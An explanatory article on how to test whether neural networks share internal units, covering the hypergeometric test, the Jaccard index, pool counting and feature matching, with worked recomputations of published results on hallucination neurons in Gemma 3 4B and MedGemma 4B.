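# Testing whether two models share internal units: the hypergeometric test, the Jaccard index and the choice of null

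## What is compared, and the example used throughout

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its output. Much work in the field produces a short list of these parts, such as a few neurons whose activity predicts when a language model will refuse a request or invent a fact. A researcher with two such lists, from two models or two datasets, can count the entries that appear on both. Shared entries may be evidence of a shared mechanism, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many entries would match by chance. "Chance" needs a careful definition here because neither list was drawn at random.

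### Units and unit sets

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the token's running vector, called the residual stream.

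A feedforward neuron is one entry of the wide intermediate vector z inside the feedforward block. The block multiplies z by a matrix W to get its output, so neuron j contributes its activation z_j times the j-th column of W. Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model from Google with about 4 billion parameters, has 34 layers with 10,240 such neurons in each. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), uses "neuron" more broadly for any single entry of an activation vector, including the entries of a layer's output, so two studies that both count neurons can be counting different things.

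An attention head is one of several operations that run in parallel inside an attention block. Each head gathers information from some token positions and adds its result to the residual stream. A model has far fewer heads than neurons, which makes heads easy to list and test one by one, but a head outputs a vector, which is harder to interpret than the single number a neuron outputs.

Many neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Mueller and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, which no sensible label would cover. One response to this problem is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation vector of n numbers as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a dictionary of M directions with M much larger than n. An SAE feature is one entry of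 that dictionary, so unlike a neuron, it exists only once someone has trained an SAE. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, with dictionaries for the 4B model ranging from about 16,000 entries to about a million.

A unit is a neuron, an attention head or a feature, and a unit set is the list of units that a selection procedure returns. One common procedure is top-k ranking, in which the researcher scores every unit and keeps the k highest. The score is often causal, meaning that the researcher replaces the unit's activation with another value, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Another common procedure is thresholding, which uses the same scores but keeps every unit above a fixed value, so the size of the set depends on the data.

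An L1-penalised probe scores and selects units in one step. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict a label, such as "this answer is false", from the activity of all units at once. The training loss is the classifier's error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The best weight for a unit is exactly zero unless moving it away from zero lowers the error faster than it raises the penalty. Most weights end up at zero, and the units with non-zero weights form the set, whose size the researcher does not fix in advance.

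The selection procedure includes the prompts, the labels, the score and the cutoff, since changing any of these can change the set of selected units. For example, in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained an L1 probe on Nemotron-Mini-4B, an NVIDIA model, using general-knowledge questions. The probe selected 131 neurons when the prompt asked for a direct answer and 55 when it asked the model to think step by step first.

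### Two questions, and the meaning of chance

Measuring overlap can answer either of two questions. The first is whether two tasks or two datasets pick out the same units in a single model. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) compares the top k neurons for a label, such as an emotion, when the input is audio with the top k for the same label when it is text. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares sets of neurons that help to recognise machine-written text in BERT, an older language model, with one set for each system that generated the text. In both cases, a given layer and number identify the same neuron whatever the input.

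The other question is whether a second model uses the same units as the first. Calling units "the same" assumes that a given layer and index refer to corresponding units in both models. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 of one model and neuron 4146 in layer 16 of another are different objects, so this assumption has to be justified.

The counting is the same for both questions. The pool is the N units that could have been selected in both conditions. The two sets have sizes a and b, and their overlap, x, is the number of units in both.

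A small example shows how to judge x. One player draws three cards from a deck of 20 different cards, notes them and returns them. After a shuffle, a second player draws three, so N = 20 and a = b = 3. The second player could draw 1,140 possible hands. Of these, 680 contain none of the first player's cards, 408 contain one, 51 contain two, and 1 contains all three.

| Matching cards (x) | Hands with exactly x | Probability of x or more |
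|---|---|---|
| 0 | 680 | 1 |
| 1 | 408 | 0.404 |
| 2 | 51 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0009 |

This table assumes a null, which is an account of how overlap arises when nothing of interest is shared. Here the null is that both hands are fair draws. The last column gives the p-value for each result, which is the probability of an overlap at least as large as the one observed if the null is true. One matching card has a p-value of 0.404 and is unremarkable. Two matching cards would turn up in about one game in 22.

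For models, the null of fair draws becomes the random-selection null, which assumes that each set is drawn uniformly at random, without replacement, from the whole pool. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses this null to compare two sets of ten attention heads, and calculates the p-value with the same kind of count, using the hypergeometric distribution.

A p-value is not the probability that the null is true, and a small one does not show which alternative is true. Suppose the two players match on all three cards, which gives a p-value of 0.0009. The second player may have seen the first hand, or three cards in the deck may be slightly bent, so that anyone who reaches in tends to pull them out. The p-value is equally consistent with both explanations, but only in the first does one hand carry information about the other player's choices. Selected neurons can also overlap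 for the second kind of reason, if the selection procedure favours some neurons whatever the task.

### Hallucination neurons in Gemma and MedGemma

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six models in *H-Neurons* and claimed that a group of feedforward neurons, under 0.1% of the total, predicts when a model will hallucinate. They named these neurons H-Neurons. For Gemma 3 4B, a classifier built on these neurons told false answers from true ones with 76.9% accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A classifier built on the same number of random neurons reached 62.0%.

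The classifiers were trained only on TriviaQA but also worked on biomedical questions and on questions about things that do not exist. The H-Neuron classifier for Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, scoring 43.1% on the invented entities, below its random control at 50.6%. Gao and colleagues also reported that amplifying the neurons made models more compliant with false premises and harmful requests. When they applied the classifiers to the base models, the versions before instruction tuning, they found that the same neurons still predicted hallucination. They concluded that H-Neurons arise during pre-training.

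If that is right, independent searches on different datasets or in related models should find some of the same neurons. According to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), the original study tested whether a classifier trained on one dataset works on another, but did not compare the neuron sets themselves. Vaddi and Vaddi also used classifiers, and their results give a reason to doubt that a universal set exists. Across six domains and five models, classifiers performed much worse on domains they had not been trained on.

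Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on two models with the same architecture, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B and the medical model MedGemma 4B. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) from Google Research and Google DeepMind, MedGemma's developers started from the pretrained Gemma 3 checkpoint, continued pretraining with medical images in the mixture, and then post-trained it separately. Both models therefore derive from a common pretrained model, rather than one from the other.

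The procedure went as follows:

1. For each question the model generated ten answers with random sampling. There were 2,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (questions that people typed into a search engine).
2. A rule-based judge checked each answer for the correct text. A question with ten correct answers got the label "faithful" and one with ten incorrect answers got "hallucinated". Everything in between dropped out.
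3. For each remaining answer, the researchers computed a contribution score for every neuron. In the original definition by Gao and colleagues, this is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the feedforward output, divided by the length of the whole output, with separate averages over the tokens of the answer proper and over the other tokens.
4. An L1-penalised logistic regression learned to predict the label from the scores of all 34 × 10,240 = 348,160 neurons. Every neuron with a non-zero weight counted as an H-Neuron.

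Cavus and colleagues present the labelling of whole responses as a stricter variant of the original method, but Gao and colleagues had already used the ten-sample filter, keeping only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers. The studies do differ on refusals: Gao and colleagues left out questions the model declined to answer, whereas the judge in the later study marks an explicit refusal as incorrect. A question the model declines ten times therefore counts as a hallucination, so the probe may partly be picking up neurons associated with "I don't know".

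The resulting sets are tiny. The table gives their sizes and each probe's AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random faithful one (random guessing gives 0.5).

| Dataset | Gemma 3 4B: neurons | AUROC | MedGemma 4B: neurons | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 4 | 0.735 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 7 | 0.955 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 2 | 0.612 |

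The NQ-Open probes are weak, so their neurons are poor markers of hallucination regardless of how much they overlap with the other sets. A second Gemma run on TriviaQA, an independent replicate, returned 10 neurons with an AUROC of 0.820. Cavus and colleagues used this replicate to compare datasets within Gemma. They appear to have used the first run, which returned 9 neurons, for the comparison with MedGemma, judging by the overlap index printed beside that comparison.

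Set sizes this small depend on the procedure as much as on the model. The original study selected 0.10 per thousand of Gemma 3 4B's neurons, or about 35. *Current results*, a project page documenting an independent rerun on the same model, lists 38. Both searches kept only neurons with positive weights, which should make the sets smaller than Cavus and colleagues' rule would. The strength of the penalty probably explains part of the gap. Gao and colleagues tuned it to maximize the sum of detection accuracy and question-answering performance with the selected neurons suppressed, while Cavus and colleagues kept it fixed. The number of labelled examples also differed.

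Three sets for each model allow nine comparisons between Gemma and MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues report the overlap for only one, Gemma on TriviaQA against MedGemma on BioASQ. Both the model and the dataset change in this comparison, so it can't answer the two questions about overlap separately. Of the 9 neurons in the first set and the 7 in the second, 3 have the same address: neuron 4146 in layer 16, neuron 3593 in layer 26 and neuron 5754 in layer 29. Under the null that the sets are selected at random from 348,160 neurons, the p-value is 4.2 × 10⁻¹³. The researchers interpret the recurrence as a sign of a "partially shared core mechanism", but they do not claim that these neurons alone encode hallucination. They also ran separate checks on the stability of the selection and the effect of interventions.

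## Establishing that the units correspond, and counting the pool

The three neurons shared by Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B count as shared because their addresses match, but the count doesn't test whether the same address refers to corresponding neurons in both models. Randomly renumbering MedGemma's neurons, and moving their weights with them, would leave the model's answers unchanged but would almost certainly reduce its overlap with Gemma to zero.

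Researchers can show that units correspond by using the indices two models inherited from common weights, by training one dictionary for several models, or by matching units after separate training. The choice also affects which units belong in the pool, because a unit without a counterpart can't be part of an overlap.

### Shared indices

When one model runs on two datasets, each neuron corresponds to itself. Two models are harder to compare because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming weights and their columns of the output matrix W, doesn't change the function the layer computes. There is therefore no reason to expect similar neurons at the same index in two networks that start from different random weights. Fine-tuning, however, adjusts the weights of a trained network in place. It never moves a neuron to a new index, so neuron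 4146 of the fine-tuned model is an altered version of neuron 4146 of the original.

Fine-tuning can substantially alter a neuron by changing its incoming weights, which determine the inputs that activate it, and its output column, which determines what it adds to the residual stream. Even a neuron whose own weights stay fixed can take on a different role if its inputs from earlier layers change or later layers use its output differently. The instruction-tuned Gemma and MedGemma were trained separately, each starting from the pretrained checkpoint, so the difference between them combines two sets of changes.

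In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues measured this kind of change for learned features rather than neurons. They compared a base model, similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet, with a fine-tuned version of it. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models but gives each feature a separate output direction in each. For features of similar strength in both models, they computed the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The most common value was about 1, but the distribution had a broad tail that extended below zero. The features with low values often responded to a single token. They describe these results as preliminary, and results for crosscoder features don't establish how often neurons change. They do suggest that a unit can keep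 its index through fine-tuning while the direction attached to it changes.

For neurons, a researcher with both sets of weights can check the correspondence directly by computing the cosine between a neuron's output columns in the two models, and likewise for its incoming weights. In Gemma 3 4B, these vectors have 2,560 entries. Two unrelated random vectors of that length typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value near 1 clearly indicates a match. Checking three shared neurons takes only a handful of cosines. A high value shows that the neuron kept its weights, but not that the surrounding layers interact with it in the same way.

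### One dictionary for several models

SAE features have a common index across models only if the models use the same dictionary. The simplest way to do this is to train an SAE on one model and apply it to a descendant of that model. This works only if the descendant's activations still lie along the directions the SAE learned, and long training can change that. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, compares an early checkpoint of the small model Pythia-70m with the final one. An SAE from one checkpoint reconstructed the other's activations with an explained variance of −0.86, which is worse than always predicting their mean. Rotating the activations first raised the explained variance to 0.73. The result covers one layer of one training run, and nearly all of pretraining separates the two checkpoints, so it probably overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning.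 It is still a reason to measure how well the SAE reconstructs the second model's activations before counting features.

A crosscoder avoids the problem by learning from both models at once. For each input x it computes one activation f_i(x) per feature, then reconstructs each model's activations using that model's own decoder directions W_i. Training minimises

error in model A + error in model B + λ Σ_i f_i(x) (‖W_i^A‖ + ‖W_i^B‖).

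Because f_i(x) is a single number, feature i is active for both models or for neither, so comparing active features would show complete overlap by construction. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead compare the lengths of the feature's two decoder vectors. They count a feature as exclusive to one model if that model's vector accounts for more than 95% of the combined length.

The loss also favours shared features. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice, but it reduces the error in both models. When the dictionary is too small to hold every useful feature, training therefore gives priority to the shared ones. In the experiments, each exclusive feature had to cover more material, and exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones. The proportion of shared features in a crosscoder is partly a result of the method.

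Other designs give each model its own encoder, so the active features can differ. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary of 32,768 features for four models of one to two billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. During training, all four models used the same 128 features for a given piece of text. Half the time these were selected using the combined scores from all four encoders, and half the time using the scores from one encoder chosen at random. In the test, each encoder selected its own 128 features, and on average 58.9 features appeared in all four selections. Four random selections would have 128 × (128/32,768)³, or about 0.000008, features in common on average.

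Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, trained linear adapters that translate the activations of different models into a common space. They then used four models to train a single SAE on that space, with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the overlap divided by the number of distinct units across both sets. For pairs of models reading the same text, the index ranged from 0.591 to 0.614, so about 24 of the 32 active features matched. Pairs that included a fifth model, which was not used to train the SAE, scored 0.602 to 0.613.

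Kim and colleagues give the Jaccard index for random sets as about 0.001. Two random sets of 32 features would share 0.03 features on average, which makes the index about 0.0005, so the gap between the observed and random values is wider than they report.

Both methods train for agreement, so neither gap shows that the models learned the same features independently. The adapters' training objective pulls different models' representations of the same text together. Kim and colleagues also screened their models beforehand, keeping only those whose activations a linear map could align with a Llama model's. Accepted models scored at least 90% on the screening task and rejected ones at most 5%, so the result doesn't extend to arbitrary pairs of models.

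Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their training optimises part of what they measure, and one of their experiments indicates how much. For each feature, they took the 50 text positions that activated it most in each model and counted how many coincided. In an early configuration, the typical overlap was 20 of 50. It fell to 10 when they removed the part of the loss that trains one model's features to reconstruct another model's activations.

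Comparing against separately trained SAEs that are matched afterwards is a stricter test than comparing against random selection. In the final version, two models sharing the dictionary typically had 37 of the 50 positions in common, compared with 15 for the matched SAEs. Shared training therefore increases the overlap considerably, but some overlap exists without it.

The overlap also depends on how the features are selected. With SPARC, an earlier shared-dictionary method, the top-50 overlap was 34 when the four models selected features jointly and 0 when each selected alone. Ognev and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in how much of the dictionary each model uses, rather than to active disagreement. Even so, joint selection can't serve as evidence of overlap.

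### Matching units after separate training

Separately trained SAEs have no common feature index, even when they are trained on the same layer of the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that reordering an SAE's features doesn't change what it computes. To compare two SAEs, they first pair the features by similarity.

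If both SAEs describe the same activations, the natural way to compare two features is the cosine between their decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They run it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, and count a feature as shared only if both runs give it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

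Decoder cosine is unreliable between independently trained models because their activation vectors can have different numbers of dimensions, and even when the numbers match, the coordinates need not line up. *Features of SAEs are universal* reports cosines above 0.9 between the SAEs of independently trained Pythia-70m models, but also concludes that the models' activations differ by a random rotation. These findings are hard to reconcile, because after a random rotation in 512 dimensions, a typical feature's best match should have a cosine of only about 0.2.

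Activation correlation doesn't depend on coordinates. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran pairs of models on the same text and matched each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most. The models must share a tokenizer so that their activations line up token by token. Several features can have the same match, and Lan and colleagues removed these cases from their main results.

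#### Why best matches need their own baseline

The hypergeometric test doesn't apply to the number of matches that such a search returns. In the card game, a card in the second hand either is or isn't one of the first player's cards, and the size of the deck fixes the probability. In a search for best matches, a feature counts as shared if the most similar of thousands of candidates passes a threshold. The probability of passing depends on how similar unrelated features tend to be, which the hypergeometric formula doesn't include. This probability also rises with the number of candidates, whereas a bigger deck makes matching cards less likely.

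Suppose every feature in two SAEs fires on exactly one token in a sample of 10,000. The probability that two unrelated features fire on the same token, and so correlate perfectly, is 1 in 10,000. But each feature in the first SAE has 32,768 candidates in the second. The probability that at least one of them fires on the same token is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^32,768, or 96%, so nearly every feature would have a perfect match by chance. Most real features fire more often than this, but rare features in a short sample come close.

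Cosine thresholds are safer. The highest cosine between a given direction and M random directions in d dimensions is roughly √(2 ln M / d). This is 0.16 for 32,768 candidates in 768 dimensions, the setting of one of Paulo and Belrose's comparisons, and their threshold of 0.7 is far above it. But trained features are not random directions. They may be concentrated in the directions that the model's activations use most, which would make unrelated features more similar than the formula implies.

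A better baseline is to repeat the entire search where no real correspondence exists. For activation correlation, the researcher can shuffle the text positions in one model's record, which preserves how often each feature fires but breaks the link between the models. For decoder cosine, the researcher can replace one dictionary with the same number of random directions, preferably with the same overall spread as the trained ones. The search then uses the same number of candidates, threshold and filters as the original. Repeating this many times shows how many matches to expect by chance, and the p-value is the proportion of runs with at least as many matches as the real data.

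Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs after the search, comparing their best-correlated pairs with random pairings. They also compared groups of related features with random groups of the same size. These tests can show that the features' geometry is more similar when the pairing is right, but not how many pairs a search would find by chance, because the random pairs weren't chosen as the best of thousands of candidates.

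The hypergeometric test becomes usable again if the researcher fixes a one-to-one matching of the two dictionaries before seeing which features the selection procedure returns. Each matched pair then counts as one card, and N is the number of pairs. The matching and the selection should use different text. Otherwise, features paired because they fired together on a dataset will tend to get similar scores on that dataset, and the overlap will partly reflect the matching.

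#### How many features match

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) applied Paulo and Belrose's protocol to a far smaller dictionary, trained on a reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. They trained the dictionary five times and compared every pair of runs.

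| Features in the dictionary | Model | Matched between seeds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 93.3% | Venhoff and colleagues |
| about 32,000 | Pythia-160M | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| about 131,000 | Llama 3 8B | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

The rows differ in more than dictionary size, but Paulo and Belrose also varied size alone on Pythia-160M and found that larger dictionaries had lower match rates. Allowing more features to be active at once also lowered the rate, while longer training raised it. Older SAE designs that train with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Match rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the SAEs had similar designs and amounts of training.

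Some features without a match are still meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other SAE was unrelated, with a cosine of 0.10. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features still appeared in just one SAE. Paulo and Belrose, in their 2025 preprint, attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima.

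One-to-one matching can also miss a counterpart that is spread over several features. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tried to rebuild the decoder directions of one SAE from those of another trained with a different seed. A single direction was enough to rebuild only 20%. Combinations of a few directions preserved the links between features in neighbouring layers better than single directions, random combinations or permuted combinations did. Low overlap after one-to-one matching may therefore mean that two SAEs divided the same information differently.

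High match rates need checking as well. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They suspect that the shared seed contributed to another group's success in matching features between adjacent layers.

### Counting the pool

Under random selection, the expected overlap is ab/N. Counting units that the selection procedure could never have returned makes N too large and the expected overlap too small, so any overlap looks more surprising than it should. In the earlier card game, two or more matches between hands of three had a probability of 0.046 with a deck of 20. If someone also counted 20 cards that were locked in a drawer during the game, N would be 40 and the same result would appear to have a probability of 0.011.

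Biologists face this problem when they compare lists of genes or proteins. Bessarabova, Ishkin and colleagues (2012), in *Knowledge-based analysis of proteomics data*, describe a standard analysis that uses a hypergeometric test to assess the overlap between the proteins that changed in an experiment and the proteins in a known biological pathway. The result depends strongly on the background, the biologists' term for the pool. If the experiment used a microarray, a chip that measures a fixed set of genes, Bessarabova and colleagues recommend using the genes on that chip as the background, not the whole human genome. A given tissue noticeably expresses only about 10% of human protein-coding genes, so the difference can be large.

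The pathway database limits the background too. The largest set of pathways that Bessarabova and colleagues discuss covers about 9,000 of the more than 24,000 proteins with a known function. A protein outside those pathways cannot appear in the overlap. For two experiments, the background should likewise contain only the genes that both tested.

For models too, the pool contains only units that both studies searched. If one study searched layers 10 to 20 and another searched the whole model, the pool is the units in layers 10 to 20. Any units that the second study selected from other layers must also be removed from its set, so b shrinks along with N. For a study of SAE features at one layer, the pool is that layer's dictionary, however many other SAEs the developers released.

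The pool must also exclude features that are dead (never activate) in either model. In the SPARC dictionary, Gemma's encoder used only about a quarter of the 32,768 features when it selected them on its own, while the other models used most of them. The pool for comparing Gemma with any of the others is therefore roughly 8,000 features.

Rare features are harder to classify. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, Ognev and colleagues found that 10,776 features of their shared dictionary were active on at least 0.1% of tokens in all four models, while 19,190 fell below that level in every model. Many of the latter could still become active on specialised text, so a researcher should measure activity on the datasets used in the comparison.

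The sample must also be long enough. Of the features that seemed specific to one model in a sample of 20,000 tokens, only 22% still seemed so in the longer sample, while 36% turned out to be shared and 42% fell below the threshold.

If the features had to be matched across the two models, only matched pairs belong in the pool. At a match rate of 30%, a dictionary of 131,000 features gives about 39,000 pairs. The test excludes selected features without a match, but the researcher should report how many there were, since they may be evidence that the two sets differ.

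A unit's eligibility should not depend on its task score. Removing units because they scored poorly would shrink the pool towards the selected sets and could hide a real overlap. Eligible units can still have very unequal chances of selection, which is an issue to address when choosing the null.

In the Gemma and MedGemma comparison, the probe had access to all 348,160 neurons in both models, so no layers need to be excluded from the pool, but any neuron that was inactive throughout either model's answers should be. With three shared neurons and sets this small, the p-value is roughly proportional to 1/N³, where N is the pool size. If only one neuron in ten were eligible, the p-value would rise about a thousandfold, from 4.2 × 10⁻¹³ to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. A miscounted pool is therefore very unlikely to explain the overlap.

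## Computing the probability of the overlap

Once we have counted the pool, a single formula gives the p-value, and the game with 20 cards shows where that formula comes from. The first player's hand is fixed before the second player draws, so the only randomness left is in which cards the second player picks.

### The hypergeometric formula

Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k items from n. Fix set A, with its a units, and draw b units at random from the pool of N. There are C(N, b) possible draws. A draw that shares exactly x units with A takes x of the a units inside A, which can happen in C(a, x) ways, and the other b − x from the N − a units outside it, which can happen in C(N − a, b − x) ways. So

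P(X = x) = C(a, x) · C(N − a, b − x) / C(N, b).

In the card game, the probability of exactly two matches is therefore 51 / 1,140, where 51 = 3 × 17 is the number of such hands in the earlier table. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities of every overlap from x up to the size of the smaller set.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* derives the formula in the same way for its sets of ten attention heads, but a misprint in one equation puts the overlap x in the denominator where the number of units drawn should be. Checking that the probabilities of all possible overlaps add up to 1 is a quick way to catch such errors.

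Fixing A may look like a cheat, since both sets came from a selection procedure. Kalinka (2013), in *The probability of drawing intersections*, starts instead from two separate urns with the same contents and draws a items from one and b from the other. Counting all the pairs of draws with x items in common gives

P(X = x) = C(N, x) · C(N − x, a − x) · C(N − a, b − x) / (C(N, a) · C(N, b)),

which simplifies to the formula above. The answer is also the same if A and B swap roles. It follows that only one of the sets has to be random. If B is a uniform draw that takes no account of A, the formula holds however A came about. (Whether any real selection procedure resembles a uniform draw is a separate matter, which the choice of null has to settle.) Nor does it matter that an L1 probe doesn't fix the size of its set in advance, because the test takes the sizes as they turned out.

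The expected overlap follows without any counting. Each of the b drawn units has probability a/N of being in A, so the average overlap is ab/N. Bussemaker, Ward and Boorsma (2007), in *Dissecting complex transcriptional responses using pathway-level scores based on prior information*, explain it for sets of genes: if a given fraction of all genes belongs to B, the same fraction of A should belong to B by chance. The variance is

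b · (a/N) · (1 − a/N) · (N − b)/(N − 1).

The expected overlap is large, for example, in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021), which studied M-BERT, an older multilingual model that represents each word as a vector of 768 numbers, called neurons in the paper. For a grammatical attribute such as number (singular or plural), one of the paper's methods computed each neuron's average value for the words with each label and ranked the neurons by how far the averages differed. The paper then compared the top 100 neurons for different languages.

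Two random sets of 100 neurons out of 768 would share 100 × 100 / 768 = 13.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The sets for grammatical number in Spanish and in French shared 70. Antverg and Belinkov give only the expected value, but the hypergeometric probability of sharing 70 or more is about 7 × 10⁻⁵¹. Even an overlap of 19 would have had a p-value of 0.045.

A raw count can't replace this calculation when the sets differ in size. When Kalinka grouped biological traits by the number of genes they shared across humans, mice and zebrafish, the developmental traits, which involve many genes, were spread over three of the four groups. Grouping by p-value instead separated the four types of trait cleanly.

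### A shortcut for small sets

When the sets are tiny and the pool is huge, the p-value is close to

C(a, x) · C(b, x) · x! / Nˣ.

There are C(a, x) · C(b, x) · x! ways to choose x units from A and x from B and pair them up. The two units in any one pair are the same with probability about 1/N, so all x pairs match with probability about 1/Nˣ. Adding this probability over all the pairings gives the formula.

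For the 9 Gemma neurons and 7 MedGemma neurons with 3 in common, the result is 84 × 35 × 6 / 348,160³, or 4.2 × 10⁻¹³. It differs from the exact value by less than 0.01%. This p-value is so sensitive to the size of the pool because the denominator contains Nˣ.

The shortcut works if the expected overlap ab/N is well below 1. Above that, it counts the same draw repeatedly, because a draw that shares more than x units with A contains many different groups of x matching pairs. For two sets of 10 heads out of 512, the expected overlap is 0.2, and the shortcut gives a probability of 2.17 × 10⁻⁷ for sharing at least 5, close to the exact value of 2.12 × 10⁻⁷. For two sets of 100 neurons out of 768, the expected overlap is 13, and the shortcut gives nearly 10,000 as the probability of sharing at least 13.

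Kalinka also describes an approximation for when one set is small relative to the pool, whatever the size of the other. It treats each of the b units as an independent trial that succeeds with probability a/N. The resulting binomial distribution has the right mean and a slightly larger variance. Software computes the exact value immediately, so the approximations are mainly useful for checking published numbers by hand.

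### Recomputing the published values

Cavus and colleagues report three p-values for overlaps between their sets of hallucination neurons, one across models and two between datasets within Gemma. All three use the pool of 348,160 neurons. The TriviaQA set has 9 neurons in the first run and 10 in the replicate.

| Gemma on TriviaQA compared with | a | b | Shared (x) | Expected overlap | p, as printed | p, recomputed |
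|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma on BioASQ | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.00023 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| MedGemma on BioASQ | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0.00018 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Gemma on NQ-Open, replicate | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.00011 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Gemma on NQ-Open, first run | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.00010 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The first two p-values are correct, and we can tell from them that the first comparison used the run with 10 neurons and the second used the run with 9. If the runs were swapped, the p-values would be 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 6.0 × 10⁻¹³, respectively.

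The comparison with NQ-Open doesn't fit either run. Its printed p-value matches a TriviaQA set of 9 neurons, but its printed Jaccard index of 0.077, or 1/13, requires 10, since 10 + 4 − 1 = 13. With 9 neurons, the index would be 1/12, or 0.083. The two numbers most likely come from different runs. The difference between p-values of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ doesn't matter, but readers can find the mismatch only because the paper gives the set sizes elsewhere.

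#### Why a, b, x and N all belong in the report

A reader can't recover the counts a, b, x and N from a p-value alone, because many combinations give the same result, or from an overlap index alone, because it leaves out the size of the pool. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* computes x from the Jaccard index J of two sets of n heads as 2nJ/(1 + J), rounded down. This can give the wrong count if J has already been rounded. If two sets of 10 heads share 5, J is 1/3, but entering it as 0.33 gives 4.96, which rounds down to 4. Rounding to the nearest whole number avoids the error.

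The size of the pool usually has the largest effect on the p-value. *Genoppi is an open-source software for robust and standardized integration* (Pintacuda, Lassen and colleagues, 2021) reports 33 proteins that bind to the protein BCL2 in neurons and 108 in a cancer cell line, with 23 in common and a p-value of 7.8 × 10⁻¹¹. Solving the formula for N gives a pool of about 560 proteins, which is plausible for a method that counts only proteins the experiment detected. With a pool of 20,000, roughly the number of human protein-coding genes, the same counts would give a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

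Readers also need to know how many comparisons the researchers made. If Cavus and colleagues had tried all nine comparisons between Gemma and MedGemma and picked the smallest p-value, the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, would multiply it by nine, giving 3.8 × 10⁻¹², which is still tiny. The correction matters more for a study that compares dozens of sets and finds p-values near 0.01.

Trying several cutoffs is a less visible form of the same problem. Bussemaker and colleagues tested whether a drug had activated a known group of genes, and varied how much a gene's activity had to rise before it counted as activated. The p-value changed with the cutoff. The lowest p-value was slightly lower than that of a t-test on all the genes, which needs no cutoff, but they note that correcting for the search over cutoffs removes this advantage. A researcher who compares the top k neurons of two models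 should therefore fix k before looking at the overlap, or report the p-value for every k.

### Fisher's exact test and the lower tail

Some software offers the same calculation under the name of Fisher's exact test. The input is a table that sorts every unit in the pool by whether it is in A and whether it is in B. For the Gemma and MedGemma comparison, the table is:

| | In the MedGemma set | Not in the MedGemma set |
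|---|---|---|
| In the Gemma set | 3 | 6 |
| Not in the Gemma set | 4 | 348,147 |

The one-sided version of the test gives the probability of an overlap at least as large as the one observed, which is exactly the hypergeometric p-value. *Consensus transcriptional regulatory networks of coronavirus-infected human cells* describes an R package, GeneOverlap, that tests the overlap of two gene sets this way. The researchers set the pool at 25,000 genes, a deliberately low estimate of the number that human cells transcribe, which makes the p-values larger and the test more conservative.

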